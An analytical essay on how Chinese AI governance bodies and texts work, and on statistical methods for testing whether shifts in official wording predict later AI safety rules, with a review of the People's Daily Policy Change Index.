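# How well official Chinese AI discourse predicts later AI safety policy

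## Which Chinese texts speak about AI, and who makes the rules

China governs AI through a mixture of Communist Party instructions, state laws, ministry rules and technical standards. The Party and the government also write about AI often, in the decisions of Party meetings, leaders' speeches, economic plans and essays signed by ministers. Analysts abroad read these texts closely because leaders settle policy in closed meetings, and the published wording is most of what outsiders can see. The value of this practice depends on whether policy follows when Chinese leaders change how they speak about AI risk.

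Official discourse here means texts and speeches issued in the name of the Party, the state or their senior officials. These can be hard to interpret. In July 2024, for example, the Party's Central Committee called on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, thought the clause potentially consequential but could not tell from it which threats the Party had in mind or what sort of oversight it wanted. Interpreting such a clause further requires some background on who writes these texts, whether they are binding, and what the Chinese word for "safety" covers.

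### The Party, the state and the regulators

The Party stands above the state, in law as well as in practice. Article 3 of the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which governs how laws are made, puts all legislation under the Party's leadership. The Central Committee, a body of some two hundred senior officials, meets in full session (a "plenum") about once a year. Between plenums, the Politburo, roughly two dozen of those officials under General Secretary Xi Jinping, runs the Party. At Politburo study sessions, members hear a lecture that staff and experts prepare well in advance, and Xi then gives closing remarks on the subject.

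On the state side, the National People's Congress (NPC) is the legislature. It meets in full once a year, so its much smaller Standing Committee passes most laws. The State Council is the cabinet, and the ministries answer to it. The industry ministry is responsible for the companies that build and sell AI. The science ministry funds research, and its expert committee wrote a set of AI ethics norms in 2021. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, drafts the five-year plans and guides large investments. Several parts of the state compete to lead AI governance, according to Sheehan, so an ambitious document from one ministry may be an attempt to gain authority rather than a settled plan.

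Most of the binding AI rules come from another body, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet and of AI. The CAC is both a Party office and a state agency, with one staff working under two names. Such hybrids are a normal part of Chinese rule-making. *NPC 2023* (2023), from NPC Observer, a website that tracks the legislature, gives the example of the State Cryptography Administration, a Party entity with a nominal state identity that got its power to issue rules from a statute. Because the CAC belongs to both the Party and the state, Party language can reach the regulator in few steps.

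The last body, TC260, is the least known and one of the most active on AI safety. It is the national committee for cybersecurity standards, and it drafts most Chinese standards on AI safety. Companies that will have to follow a standard often help write it. When TC260 published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that the CAC had guided the work and that research institutes, companies and a data centre belonging to the CAC had taken part.

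### Laws, rules, standards and frameworks

The documents these bodies issue differ greatly in legal force. Only the NPC or its Standing Committee can pass a law. The Standing Committee normally debates a bill at three meetings, which typically takes six to fourteen months according to NPC Observer, and it normally publishes the draft for at least thirty days of comment. The process can go faster when everyone agrees or in an emergency. If disagreement holds a bill up for two years, the legislature's leaders may end the deliberation. Only a law can do certain things, such as create a crime.

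Administrative regulations, which the State Council issues, rank below laws. Departmental rules come next, and a ministry or a body like the CAC can issue them on its own, or jointly with others when a matter crosses ministries. China's main AI rules take this form because it is quick, requiring only a meeting of the ministry's leadership and the signature of its head. The CAC has led binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI services. But under the Legislation Law, a departmental rule must implement a higher law or State Council decision, and it cannot add to the duties of citizens or companies without a basis in one.

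Standards are technical documents. A code beginning with "GB" marks a mandatory national standard, and one beginning with "GB/T" marks a recommended one. SESEC's *Chinese Standardization*, a guide from Europe's standards office in China, says that all Chinese standards are voluntary except mandatory national ones. *Standardization Law*, China Justice Observer's summary of the statute, says that nobody may sell a product or provide a service that fails a mandatory standard, while the state only encourages companies to adopt recommended ones.

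China's regime for labelling AI-generated content shows how agencies, regulations and technical standards work together. In March 2025 the CAC, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator jointly issued a labelling rule (Loeb & Loeb, *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1*, 2025). It implemented labelling requirements from China's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI (Inside Privacy, *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*, 2025). A mandatory standard issued the same day, GB 45438-2025, set out the technical method, and both took effect that September.

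A framework is weaker than any of these. It sets out principles, lists risks and suggests countermeasures, but a company can ignore it without breaking the law. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the main example.

In practice, regulators blur the formal line between binding and voluntary standards. GB/T 45654-2025, on the basic safety of generative AI services, is only a recommended standard. But a company must file a chatbot with the CAC before launching it to the Chinese public, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports that filing means passing the regulator's standards, so the standard is in effect a condition of launching. The pressure to comply probably weakens after launch. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes a note expressing doubt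 about how enforceable the stricter parts are, given how hard Chinese developers compete and how fast they update their models.

Something similar may happen to the Framework. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, acknowledged in a television interview that it is not compulsory, but called it a ruler that regulators can measure companies against. 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reproduces the exchange. This is one scholar's expectation, which is much weaker evidence than the filing requirement.

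### Which texts carry weight

The table ranks nine kinds of text separately by authority and by closeness to action, with 1 as the highest. The rankings are unofficial judgements, and the middle places are open to argument.

| Kind of text | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Authority | Closeness to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenum decision | A drafting group under the Politburo; the Central Committee adopts it | Party bodies and officials, through Party discipline | 1 | 5 |
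| Five-year plan | The Central Committee sets the direction, the NDRC drafts, the NPC approves | Government bodies; no company directly | 2 | 4 |
| Politburo readout | Party staff; the state news agency Xinhua publishes it | Officials, politically | 3 | 6 |
| Leader's speech | The leader's staff | Officials, politically | 4 | 7 |
| Legislative plan | The NPC Standing Committee or the State Council | Nobody outside government; items can slip | 5 | 3 |
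| Draft rule | The CAC or a ministry | Nobody until the final version | 6 | 1 |
| Minister's essay | The minister's office | Nobody outside the ministry | 7 | 8 |
| Standards work plan | TC260 or a similar committee | The committee's own drafters | 8 | 2 |
| Think-tank report | Researchers, often in state institutes | Nobody | 9 | 9 |

The two rankings differ. Texts from the top of the system are vague and their implementation is left to other bodies, while the texts closest to action come from bodies that few people outside the field have heard of. This makes useful forecasting harder. A draft rule is an excellent guide to the final rule, but only because it already contains most of what a forecaster would be trying to predict. Predictions based on the texts in the upper rows are more interesting.

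Plenum decisions rank first because they set the direction for everyone below. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Ng (2024), a researcher at the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, counted them among the most authoritative indications of the leadership's thinking. Ng called the 2024 clause one of the strongest public signs of the leadership's concern about AI safety, but left open how anyone would carry out the clause, which named no ministry and set no deadline.

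A readout is a short, carefully worded official summary of a closed meeting. According to the remarks published after the April 2025 study session on AI, Xi called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response", as translated in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). This is more specific than most such language because it at least names functions that an agency could build.

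Speeches are harder to classify because the audience matters. Global Times' *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) covers Xi's address to an international conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He said that AI must always remain under human control and, in the same passage, urged all sides to oppose stretching the idea of national security too far in AI. The remark about human control could be guidance for Chinese regulators, while the one about national security reads more like a complaint about other governments.

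A minister's essay has narrower official backing. In September 2026 the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, called for quickly building a system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Chen runs the intelligence service and does not write AI rules. But the essay appeared in a magazine that the CAC publishes, so the regulator was at least willing to print his argument.

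Legislative plans are the most useful of the routine documents. The Standing Committee must publish its plans, and the State Council must coordinate its own annual plan with them. Since 2023 the law has also required the Standing Committee to step up legislation in "emerging fields", which NPC Observer takes to include AI. When a law appears on a plan, someone has been assigned to draft it, but they may not finish. Standards committees publish similar lists on a smaller scale. In January 2025, for example, TC260 published a draft listing the AI safety standards that exist and those it intends to write.

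Most think-tank reports are not official discourse, but analysts read them because academics fill the government's advisory bodies and have more say in policy than company executives do, at least by Sheehan's account. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, commenting in CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI*, says that in their papers, experts close to the state usually study the technology, identify its benefits and dangers, and then recommend what regulators should do. Some of those recommendations become policy, but many experts are making recommendations at any one time, and it is easy to remember only the ones who turned out to be right.

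### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which English speakers can usually keep apart. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026), a paper from Wuhan University, borrows a simple distinction in which safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm that something in the surroundings may do to the system. A car that misreads the road because its sensors are poor has a safety problem, while a car that a hacker has taken over has a security problem and soon a safety problem as well. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, English readers could learn something about its priorities from the change, but the usual Chinese translation of both names uses *anquan*.

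*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which maps how terms connect in AI policy documents, counted 196 uses of *anquan* in its Chinese texts and found the word more central to the network of terms than "artificial intelligence".

Party leaders have said for years that China must ensure AI is "*anquan*, reliable and controllable", a formula with at least four plausible meanings.

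"Safety" can mean control of content. The generative AI standard GB/T 45654-2025 lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it every month. According to CSET's note on the draft, the standard is mainly meant to stop AI from producing material the Party finds objectionable, from pornography to criticism of one-party rule.

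It can mean cybersecurity, which is TC260's original business: protecting models and data from attack, and networks from attackers who use AI.

It can mean national security, including freedom from dependence on foreign technology. Sheehan thinks leaders mostly meant this by the formula in earlier years, when "controllable" referred to China's sovereign control over the technology. Chen also writes about security in this sense, warning of a threat to "political, institutional and ideological security".

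Or it can mean that people keep control of the AI system itself, which is close to what British and American researchers mean by "AI safety". The TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes "preventing loss of control" in the title of one of its five principles.

Official English translations do not settle whether a Chinese text means "safety" or "security". TC260's own English title for an early version of the generative AI standard used "security", but CSET's translators changed it to "safety" because they judged that the text dealt mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. TC260 chose "safety" for the Framework. In state media's English translation, Xi's second observation in Shanghai was about making AI "secure and controllable", and what looks like the same Chinese phrase appears two months later in the Framework's preface. An analyst who searches English versions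 for the word "safety" will mistake translators' different word choices for changes in policy.

Context is a better guide to what *anquan* means. The 2024 plenum clause appears in a passage on public safety, near food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, while the document covers AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan therefore concludes that the clause is about large-scale threats to the public rather than censorship. China Media Project warns against this kind of optimism and argues that political control comes first in China's idea of AI safety. Its evidence is good, but it comes from the standard that chatbots have to meet before launch, while Sheehan's comes from a Party decision. Both can be right about their own document, and the meaning of *anquan* in one may not apply to the other.

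### Frontier AI and its severe risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months. Some Chinese developers are close to the frontier. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 independent assessments put the best Chinese systems some three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones.

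Severe frontier risks are the loss of human control over AI and AI help with biological, chemical, nuclear or large cyber attacks. For scale, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for an AI catastrophe at roughly dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Severe frontier risks do not include deepfakes, fraud, leaks of personal data or forbidden political content, however seriously Chinese authorities take them.

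The distinction matters because China's texts treat the two groups differently. The CAC's 2023 rule on generative AI is binding and requires providers of services that could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment before release. The assessment covers socialist values, discrimination, fair dealing, individual rights and reliability. Weapons of mass destruction and loss of control appear in TC260's Framework, which is not binding. Ng pointed out in 2024 that the regulator already makes developers assess their own models, so it could also require them to test whether the models help with biological weapons, without needing a new institution.

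## How to test whether a text predicted a policy

Suppose an analyst reads the 2024 plenum clause on AI oversight and predicts that China will soon require developers to test whether their models can help with biological weapons. A new AI rule the following spring would be weak evidence for the prediction, because Chinese regulators issue AI rules fairly often. Some rule will probably follow almost any speech, and this one may have nothing to do with weapons. The analyst can call the clause a useful guide only if they decided in advance what would count as success, and rules requiring these tests appear more often after such wording than without it.

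Economists who forecast currency crises face a similar problem. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart's *Leading indicators of currency crises* proposed watching a set of economic indicators and treating an unusual value as a warning of a crisis within 24 months. Berg and Pattillo's *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (1999) then tested the method on later crises that had not been used to set its thresholds. The same procedure can be applied to political texts with few changes.

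### Settling the terms first

The analyst first records the signal's exact wording, the document it appears in, and the date on which outsiders could first read it. The wording has to be new compared with earlier texts of the same kind, so another repetition of "*anquan*, reliable and controllable" does not count as a signal.

Even experts find it hard to decide what is new in a policy text. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, Chang, Ang and Sun (2026) asked trained coders to compare pairs of Chinese policy paragraphs and decide whether the later one continued, broadened, narrowed or reversed the earlier policy, or concerned a different policy. Two coders working separately chose the same answer for 75.6% of 119 pairs. After adjusting for agreement expected by chance, their score was 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed 88.2% of the time on whether two paragraphs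 concerned the same policy, but much less often on the direction of change. In 20 cases both coders thought the later paragraph continued, broadened or narrowed the earlier policy, but they agreed on which in only 7.

The sample deliberately included rare and awkward pairs, so experts may agree more on everyday documents. Still, an analyst who reports that Beijing has "toughened its tone" is making the kind of judgement on which these experts mostly disagreed. It is safer to have two people code the texts separately, without knowing what happened next, and to publish their disagreements.

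Next the analyst names the action and sets a deadline. A year is reasonable for a departmental rule but too short for most laws, because the Standing Committee takes so long over a bill. The analyst shouldn't extend the deadline later, since a longer one produces more hits, including lucky ones. A prediction counts as a hit if the first public draft appears by the deadline, because the draft makes the agency's intentions public. The hit stays provisional until the agency issues the final version.

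Nobody can score a signal before its deadline has passed. Berg and Pattillo point out that a person using the 24-month method in April 1997 could have learned only from warnings up to April 1995. Similarly, a speech from July 2026 with a one-year deadline can't yet be scored in December 2026, and counting it as a false alarm would make the record look worse than it is.

### The four outcome levels

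"China will act on AI safety" could mean anything from a new committee to a ban, so a prediction needs to specify how concrete the action will be.

| Outcome level | What counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A non-binding framework or a new body | TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework |
| 2 | A recommended standard or guideline | GB/T 45654-2025, on generative AI services |
| 3 | A binding rule: a law, regulation, departmental rule or mandatory standard | The CAC's 2023 rule on generative AI |
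| 4 | A binding rule aimed at severe frontier risks | Hypothetical: developers may not release a model until it passes tests for help with biological weapons |

A document's level depends on its legal form and the duty it creates. A binding rule that mentions loss of control in its opening article but imposes no duty concerning it stays at level 3. A level 1 framework does not count toward a prediction of level 4, even if it lists the same dangers.

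Enforcement needs a separate check because a voluntary standard can bind in practice, as GB/T 45654-2025 does, and a regulator may leave a binding rule unused for years. The analyst first records the document's level on the scale, then looks for an inspection, a refused filing, a fine or a product taken off the market. Changing the level to reflect enforcement would confuse a document's formal status with whether it is enforced, and evidence of enforcement often arrives much later than the document.

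### Counting in both directions

An analyst who starts from the signals will find hits and false alarms but no misses. Finding the misses requires listing every binding AI rule in the period and looking for an earlier signal of each one.

*Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (Donges, Schleussner and colleagues, 2015) presents a method based on this distinction and uses it to test whether floods set off epidemics. Applied to Chinese texts, the method's trigger rate is the share of signals that a rule follows within a set time, and its precursor rate is the share of rules that have a signal shortly before them. The two rates can differ widely. If a leader mentions AI safety every month, every rule will come after a signal and the precursor rate will be 100%, but the speeches will be useless for forecasting. If a leader mentions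 it only once in ten years and a rule follows, the trigger rate will be 100%, even though all the other rules in that decade came without a signal.

The backward search has to be wide because Chinese officials rarely present a policy change as a change. Chang and colleagues note that an agency may describe a restriction as an "optimization" or put a repeal in a routine list of outdated documents. When China lifted its zero-COVID policy in 2022, officials justified the decision in terms of economic growth and social stability. Someone looking for signs of a softer line only in health policy could have missed them, and someone searching only for the phrase "AI safety" could likewise miss signs of a change in AI safety policy.

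The next step is to compare both rates with the base rate, which is how often the action happens in a period of that length whether or not there was a signal. Impressive records tend to look weaker after this comparison. Chang and colleagues used a trained model to classify pairs of Chinese AI directives. For the years under Xi, the model classified the later text as broadening the policy in 1,147 pairs, narrowing it in 86 and reversing it in 18. An analyst who knew nothing about China and always predicted "broader" would have been right about 92% of the time when something changed. That prediction is even less informative because "broader" in their scheme covers more money as well as stricter duties.

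For events scattered at random, Donges and colleagues give a simple formula for how often luck alone will put an action inside the window:

chance of a lucky hit = 1 − (1 − window ÷ whole period)^(number of actions)

If eight rules are issued at random times over eight years, the chance that at least one falls within a given one-year window is 1 − (7/8)^8, or 66%. About two-thirds of signals would therefore look like successes even if they had no connection to later policy.

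### An example with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers. An analyst divides eight years into 32 quarters and finds new safety wording in 8 of them. For each quarter, the analyst checks whether a binding AI rule (level 3) appeared within the following year.

| | Rule within a year | No rule within a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New safety wording | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| No new wording | 15 | 9 | 24 |
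| Total | 21 | 11 | 32 |

Six hits out of eight, or 75%, is only slightly above the base rate of 66%. A rule also came within a year of 15 of the other 24 quarters, which makes 21 out of 32 overall.

The likelihood ratio measures how much the signal helps predict the action. It divides how often the signal appears before the action by how often it appears when no action follows. New wording appeared in 6 of the 21 quarters that were followed by a rule and in 2 of the 11 that were not, so the ratio is (6/21) ÷ (2/11), or about 1.6. A ratio of 1 would mean that the wording did not help predict rules.

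To turn this into a forecast, the analyst multiplies the base-rate odds by the ratio. The base rate gives odds of 21 to 11, or 1.9 to 1. Multiplying by the unrounded ratio of 1.57 gives odds of 3 to 1, so the new wording raises the probability from 66% to 75%, a modest increase. Reaching 90% would require a ratio of about 4.7. For a rare action with a 2% chance, a ratio of 1.57 raises the probability to only about 3%.

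Even this small gain might be luck. Placing the eight signals in random quarters would produce 5.25 hits on average, and six or more hits about 42% of the time.

The table also overstates the amount of evidence. A rule issued in, say, the last quarter of 2023 falls within a year of four different quarters, and the analyst counts it in all four. The 21 successful quarters could therefore come from as few as six rules. Because the windows overlap, a statistical test that treats them as 32 independent trials will give too much confidence. Donges and colleagues derive probabilities for the number of chance hits, but these hold only when events are much further apart than the length of the window. Otherwise they recommend simulation, in which a computer generates random dates thousands of times and counts how often they do as well as the real signals. Events may also cluster for reasons unrelated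 to any link between texts and rules, a problem that *Disentangling synchrony from serial dependency in paired event time series* (2019) addresses. Chinese officials might well produce several AI texts within a few months, and the simulation should keep such clusters together.

The example's ratio of 1.6 is close to what Berg and Pattillo found with real data. They tested three models of currency crises, and only the one based on the indicators of Kaminsky and colleagues was of any use. Between May 1995 and December 1997, it raised an alarm in 83 of 460 monthly observations of individual countries. A crisis followed within 24 months of 31 of those alarms (37%), compared with 24% of the observations without an alarm. These figures give a likelihood ratio of about 1.65. The model beat guessing by more than luck would easily explain, but most of its alarms were false and it missed three quarters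 of the months that came before a crisis.

Those results counted an alarm whenever the model's risk estimate was above 25%. With a cutoff of 50%, only six alarms remained, five of them correct, but they covered just 5 of the 122 months that preceded a crisis. A reader of Party documents also has to choose a cutoff. Counting only the most striking new phrases should produce fewer false alarms but more misses, and a report that gives only the false alarms or only the misses can make almost any method look good.

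### When the action has never happened

The likelihood ratio can't be calculated if the action has never occurred, because one column of the table is empty. This could easily happen at level 4. Suppose eight signals have pointed to a binding rule on severe frontier risks, all eight deadlines have passed, and no such rule has appeared. The observed success rate is zero, but it would be rash to put the ninth signal's chance at zero.

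The oldest solution is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century. The forecaster in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so after *s* successes in *n* trials, the estimated probability of success on the next trial is (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). With 0 hits in 8 signals, the estimate is 1/10, or 10%.

It also helps to ask how high the true rate could be without making eight failures in a row surprising. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact answer for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. The upper limit is 1 − α^(1/*n*), where α is the risk of error that one accepts. For eight signals and α = 5%, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31%. A signal that worked almost a third of the time could therefore have failed eight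 times running. To bring the limit below 10%, the analyst would need 29 failures and no success. (Doctors often use the shortcut 3 ÷ *n*, but according to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, it is meant for samples above 30.)

Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless just because a small trial found no harm. The same caution applies to concluding that China will never regulate frontier risks. The thoroughness of the search also matters, because an analyst who reads only published rules can't rule out a confidential instruction to a few large developers.

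The 10% depends on what the forecaster assumed at the start. Laplace's rule assumes that success is possible. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) recounts how several scholars objected to this and how Haldane, in 1932, first offered a concrete alternative, which gives separate weight to the possibility that a pattern has no exceptions. Here the pattern would be that signals of this kind never lead to a level 4 rule. If a forecaster starts by giving that a 50% chance of being true and otherwise follows Laplace, then after eight failures the next signal has a 1% chance of leading to such a rule.

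When the rule is applied to stretches of time, its answer also depends on the unit, as Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* describes. After two years without an event, the chance of one in the coming year is 25% if the forecaster counts in years and 32% if the forecaster counts in months. The gap is widest when the record is short, which is when people tend to use the rule. For level 4, then, 10% is a reasonable starting point and 31% a reasonable ceiling, but neither replaces knowledge of what regulators are drafting.

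### Scoring a forecast

Probability forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Suppose an analyst gives a 75% chance that a rule will appear. If it appears, the score is (0.75 − 1)², or about 0.06. If it does not, the score is (0.75 − 0)², or about 0.56. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

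A bad forecaster can get one good score by luck, so the useful comparison is between a forecaster's average score over many forecasts and the average of someone who knows only the base rate. In the invented example, a person who said 66% every quarter would average 0.226. A person who used the signals, saying 75% after new wording and 62.5% otherwise, would average 0.223, an improvement of a little over 1%.

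The Brier score is a poor guide for very rare events. A forecaster who always gives level 4 a probability of zero has a perfect score until it happens, and the score barely distinguishes that forecaster from a careful one who says 2%.

### How the test goes wrong

Vague wording is the most common problem. The 2024 clause called for "oversight systems", which could mean an ethics committee, a filing requirement for chatbots or a compulsory weapons test. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) defines "consequential ambiguity" as how much people with different interests would disagree about whether particular actions are consistent with a statement. A sentence that sounds precise can still be ambiguous in this sense. An analyst could give several readers the new wording and a list of possible actions, some of them made up, and ask which ones it predicts. If the readers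 accept nearly everything, the wording can't produce a false alarm, so its hits are not evidence that it predicts policy.

Matches chosen in hindsight are harder to spot, because each can look reasonable on its own. Chinese officials publish so much about AI that, once a rule exists, a reader can nearly always find an earlier sentence that seems to foreshadow it. The analyst also makes many small choices about which texts to include and how long to wait. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty* (2020), a study of attempts to measure economic policy uncertainty from newspapers, borrows the phrase "garden of forking paths" for such choices. Three definitions of a signal, three deadlines and three kinds of action make 27 versions of the test. If the versions were independent and each had a 5% chance of looking impressive by luck, at least one would do so 75% of the time. Real versions overlap, so the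 true figure is lower, but reporting only the best version still proves very little.

Currency-crisis models can lose much of their predictive power on new data. The best single indicator had a likelihood ratio of about 4 on the data used to set the thresholds, while the combined index had a ratio of 1.65 on later crises. These measures are not quite the same, but a drop is what one would expect. Berg and Pattillo insist that the real test is predicting future crises, not fitting past ones. The same standard applies to the Policy Change Index, a machine-learning project that looks for signs of coming policy changes in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. For AI policy, it means choosing the terms using the earlier years and testing them unchanged on the later ones.

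Some texts announce a decision instead of predicting it. If a minister promises new rules after the CAC has published a draft, the rules will probably arrive and the promise will count as a hit, even though the draft had already shown that rules were coming. The analyst should therefore check what was public on the date of the signal, including drafts, legislative plans and standards committees' work lists. If the action was already there, the signal should be counted separately as an announcement. Announcements can still be useful, because items on Chinese plans do slip and a renewed promise may help with the timing, but they don't show that anyone can foresee policy from a change in how leaders talk.

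The staff who prepare a Politburo study session may know about drafts that outsiders have never seen, so the General Secretary's remarks could reflect a decision already made in private. The remarks still give forecasters new information, but this possibility weakens any claim that they caused a later rule.

A text can precede a policy because the same event prompted both. For example, a popular new chatbot might alarm both the leadership and the regulator. A speech follows within weeks, and a rule follows months later because rules take longer to write. The speech precedes the rule every time this happens, and the likelihood ratio may be high, but someone who had only noticed the chatbot could have made the same forecast. A fair test compares periods with similar product launches, some with new official wording and some without. With only a handful of AI rules to study, there may not be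 enough such periods to settle the question.

In *Predicting Chinese Banking Policy Incidence Using a VAR Model*, Hsu and Fan (2021) used data from 2005 to 2017 to try to predict how many rules China's banking and insurance regulator would issue each month. The number of *People's Daily* articles mentioning "economic reform" or "financial risk" did not help predict this, but the numbers of construction policies from the State Council and rules from the foreign exchange regulator did. A model built on data up to June 2017 roughly tracked the remaining six months. Hsu and Fan conclude that the banking regulator watches what other regulators do. But they also observe that all three series rise and fall together, perhaps with the business cycle or the policy cycle, in which case the regulators may all have been reacting to the same events. The study counted rules without considering their content,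 so it did not test whether a particular phrase in the *People's Daily* could predict a particular rule.

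## What reading Party texts has predicted outside AI

The most ambitious attempt to forecast Chinese policy from official texts is the Policy Change Index, by the economists Julian TszKin Chan and Weifeng Zhong. It tracks changes in the kind of article that editors put on the front page of the *People's Daily*, rather than counting particular phrases. Other analysts watch the Politburo's study sessions and treat the choice of subject as a hint of what the leadership will do next. Both practices began well before the current interest in AI, so their record can be checked.

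### How the Policy Change Index works

Chan and Zhong (2018), in *Reading China*, argue that the priorities of the Party's newspaper should shift before policies do, because leaders use it to prepare officials and the public for new policies. The Publicity Department controls the newspaper, its editor-in-chief ranks as a minister, and the General Secretary has to approve the most important editorials. In February 1977, for example, it published a promise to uphold whatever Mao Zedong had decided. In May 1978 it carried an article arguing that practice was the only test of truth, which implied that Mao could have been wrong. Deng Xiaoping's economic reforms began seven months later.

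The index turns this idea into a number for each quarter. Chan and Zhong collected 1,910,989 articles published between May 1946 and March 2019, about 12% of which had appeared on the front page. For each quarter, they take the articles from the previous five years and train a neural network on 60% of them. The network predicts whether an article was on the front page from its text and a few facts such as its length and how many articles the newspaper ran that day. They use another 20% of the articles to choose the network's settings and the last 20% to test it. They then apply the network to articles from the quarter itself.

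Counting correct guesses would be misleading, because a network that never chose the front page would be right nearly nine times in ten. Chan and Zhong use the F1 score instead. It combines precision (the share of the network's front-page guesses that are correct) with recall (the share of real front-page articles that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The index is the gap between the score on the test articles and the score on the new quarter, ignoring the sign:

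index = |F1 (previous five years) − F1 (new quarter)|

In an invented example, if the network scores 0.80 on the old articles and 0.78 on the new ones, the index is 0.02 and the editors' priorities look stable. If the second score is 0.60, the index rises to 0.20.

The sign of the change in score doesn't matter because a rise can also reflect a shift in what the newspaper puts on its front page. In early 2004 the score fell because the newspaper, after promoting market reform consistently for a decade, began running front-page articles about poverty, the countryside and social security. In early 1993 the score rose. Reformers and conservatives had been fighting over the economy for years, so the newspaper had put similar articles on the front page one day and inside the next, and the network had learned the pattern badly. Once the reformers had the advantage, the front page became easier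 to predict.

The page numbers come with the newspaper, so nobody has to read two million articles and decide which policy each one supports. But the index doesn't show which policy is changing. To work that out for 1993 and 2004, Chan and Zhong drew samples of 75 articles from those the network had classified correctly and incorrectly, and sorted them into topics using their own judgement, already knowing what had happened next. A person doing this in early 2004 would have seen more about poverty and rural support on the front page, but would still have had to guess what the government would do about it.

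### Twelve turning points

To test the index, Chan and Zhong compiled a list of major events from well-known histories of the Chinese economy. Twelve of them fall in the years the index covers.

| Event | Date | Advance signal reported |
|---|---|---|
| First five-year plan | January 1953 | None given |
| Great Leap Forward, Mao's forced industrialisation | May 1958 | Yes, by months |
| Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against his rivals | May 1966 | No |
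| Hua Guofeng succeeds Mao | September 1976 | None given |
| Deng's economic reforms | December 1978 | Yes, by months |
| Tiananmen Square crackdown and a pause in reform | June 1989 | No |
| Faster market reform | November 1993 | Yes, first quarter of 1993 |
| Slower market reform | October 2005 | Yes, in 2004 |
| Stimulus after the global financial crisis | November 2008 | No |
| Campaign against Western ideas | April 2013 | Yes, first quarter of 2013 |
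| Renewed promise of market reform | November 2013 | Yes, the same rise |
| Cuts in excess steel and coal capacity | November 2015 | None given |

The paper therefore reports an advance signal for six of the twelve events, from five separate rises in the index. Luck is a poor explanation for this. The twelve events are spread over 273 quarters, so by the formula for lucky hits in the previous section, a rise at a random time would have about a 20% chance of coming in the five quarters before one of them. All five rises would do so by chance roughly once in 3,000 tries.

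That calculation assumes that a fixed rule picked out the five rises, but there wasn't one. The paper doesn't specify how far the index must move to count as a signal, or how soon the policy must follow. When Chan and Zhong write that the index has made no "major false alarms", the reader has to look at the graph and decide what counts as major.

The list of events has a similar weakness. Chan and Zhong took it from respected histories, which is better than choosing events to suit the graph, but they still decided which events to include, and the historians wrote with hindsight. The list omits the one-child policy and China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. Adding events could produce more misses, or it could supply a match for a rise in the graph that currently has none.

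The timing is a bigger problem than either of these. Deng toured southern China in early 1992 to revive reform, and the Party endorsed a "socialist market economy" that October. The index rose only in the first quarter of 1993, after both events. That was before the detailed programme of November 1993, but anyone following Chinese politics already knew the direction of policy. In the terms used earlier, this looks more like an announcement than a prediction.

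The lead time for the 2005 slowdown depends on which dates one uses. *Reading China* puts the rise in the first quarter of 2004 and the event in October 2005, seven quarters later. Chan and Zhong's later article, *The "Value" of Propaganda*, gives the lead as five quarters. Hu Jintao, then General Secretary, first used the slogan for the new policy in September 2004, which would make the lead two quarters. Nobody can calculate a quarter's figure until the quarter is over, so in 2013 the warning of the April campaign could have come about three weeks ahead at best.

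The network also uses information from the future. It converts words into numbers using a separate model of the language of the *People's Daily*, trained on text from 1946 to 2017. A network meant to reflect only the 1950s is therefore partly shaped by how the paper used words up to sixty years later. Chan and Zhong acknowledge this, and say a model trained only on the earlier years would be worse for lack of data. Measuring the effect would require rerunning the analysis with a language model trained only on text from the period. The rises near important events look much the same when the network is trained on two or ten years of articles instead of five, so the results don't depend on the number of years chosen.

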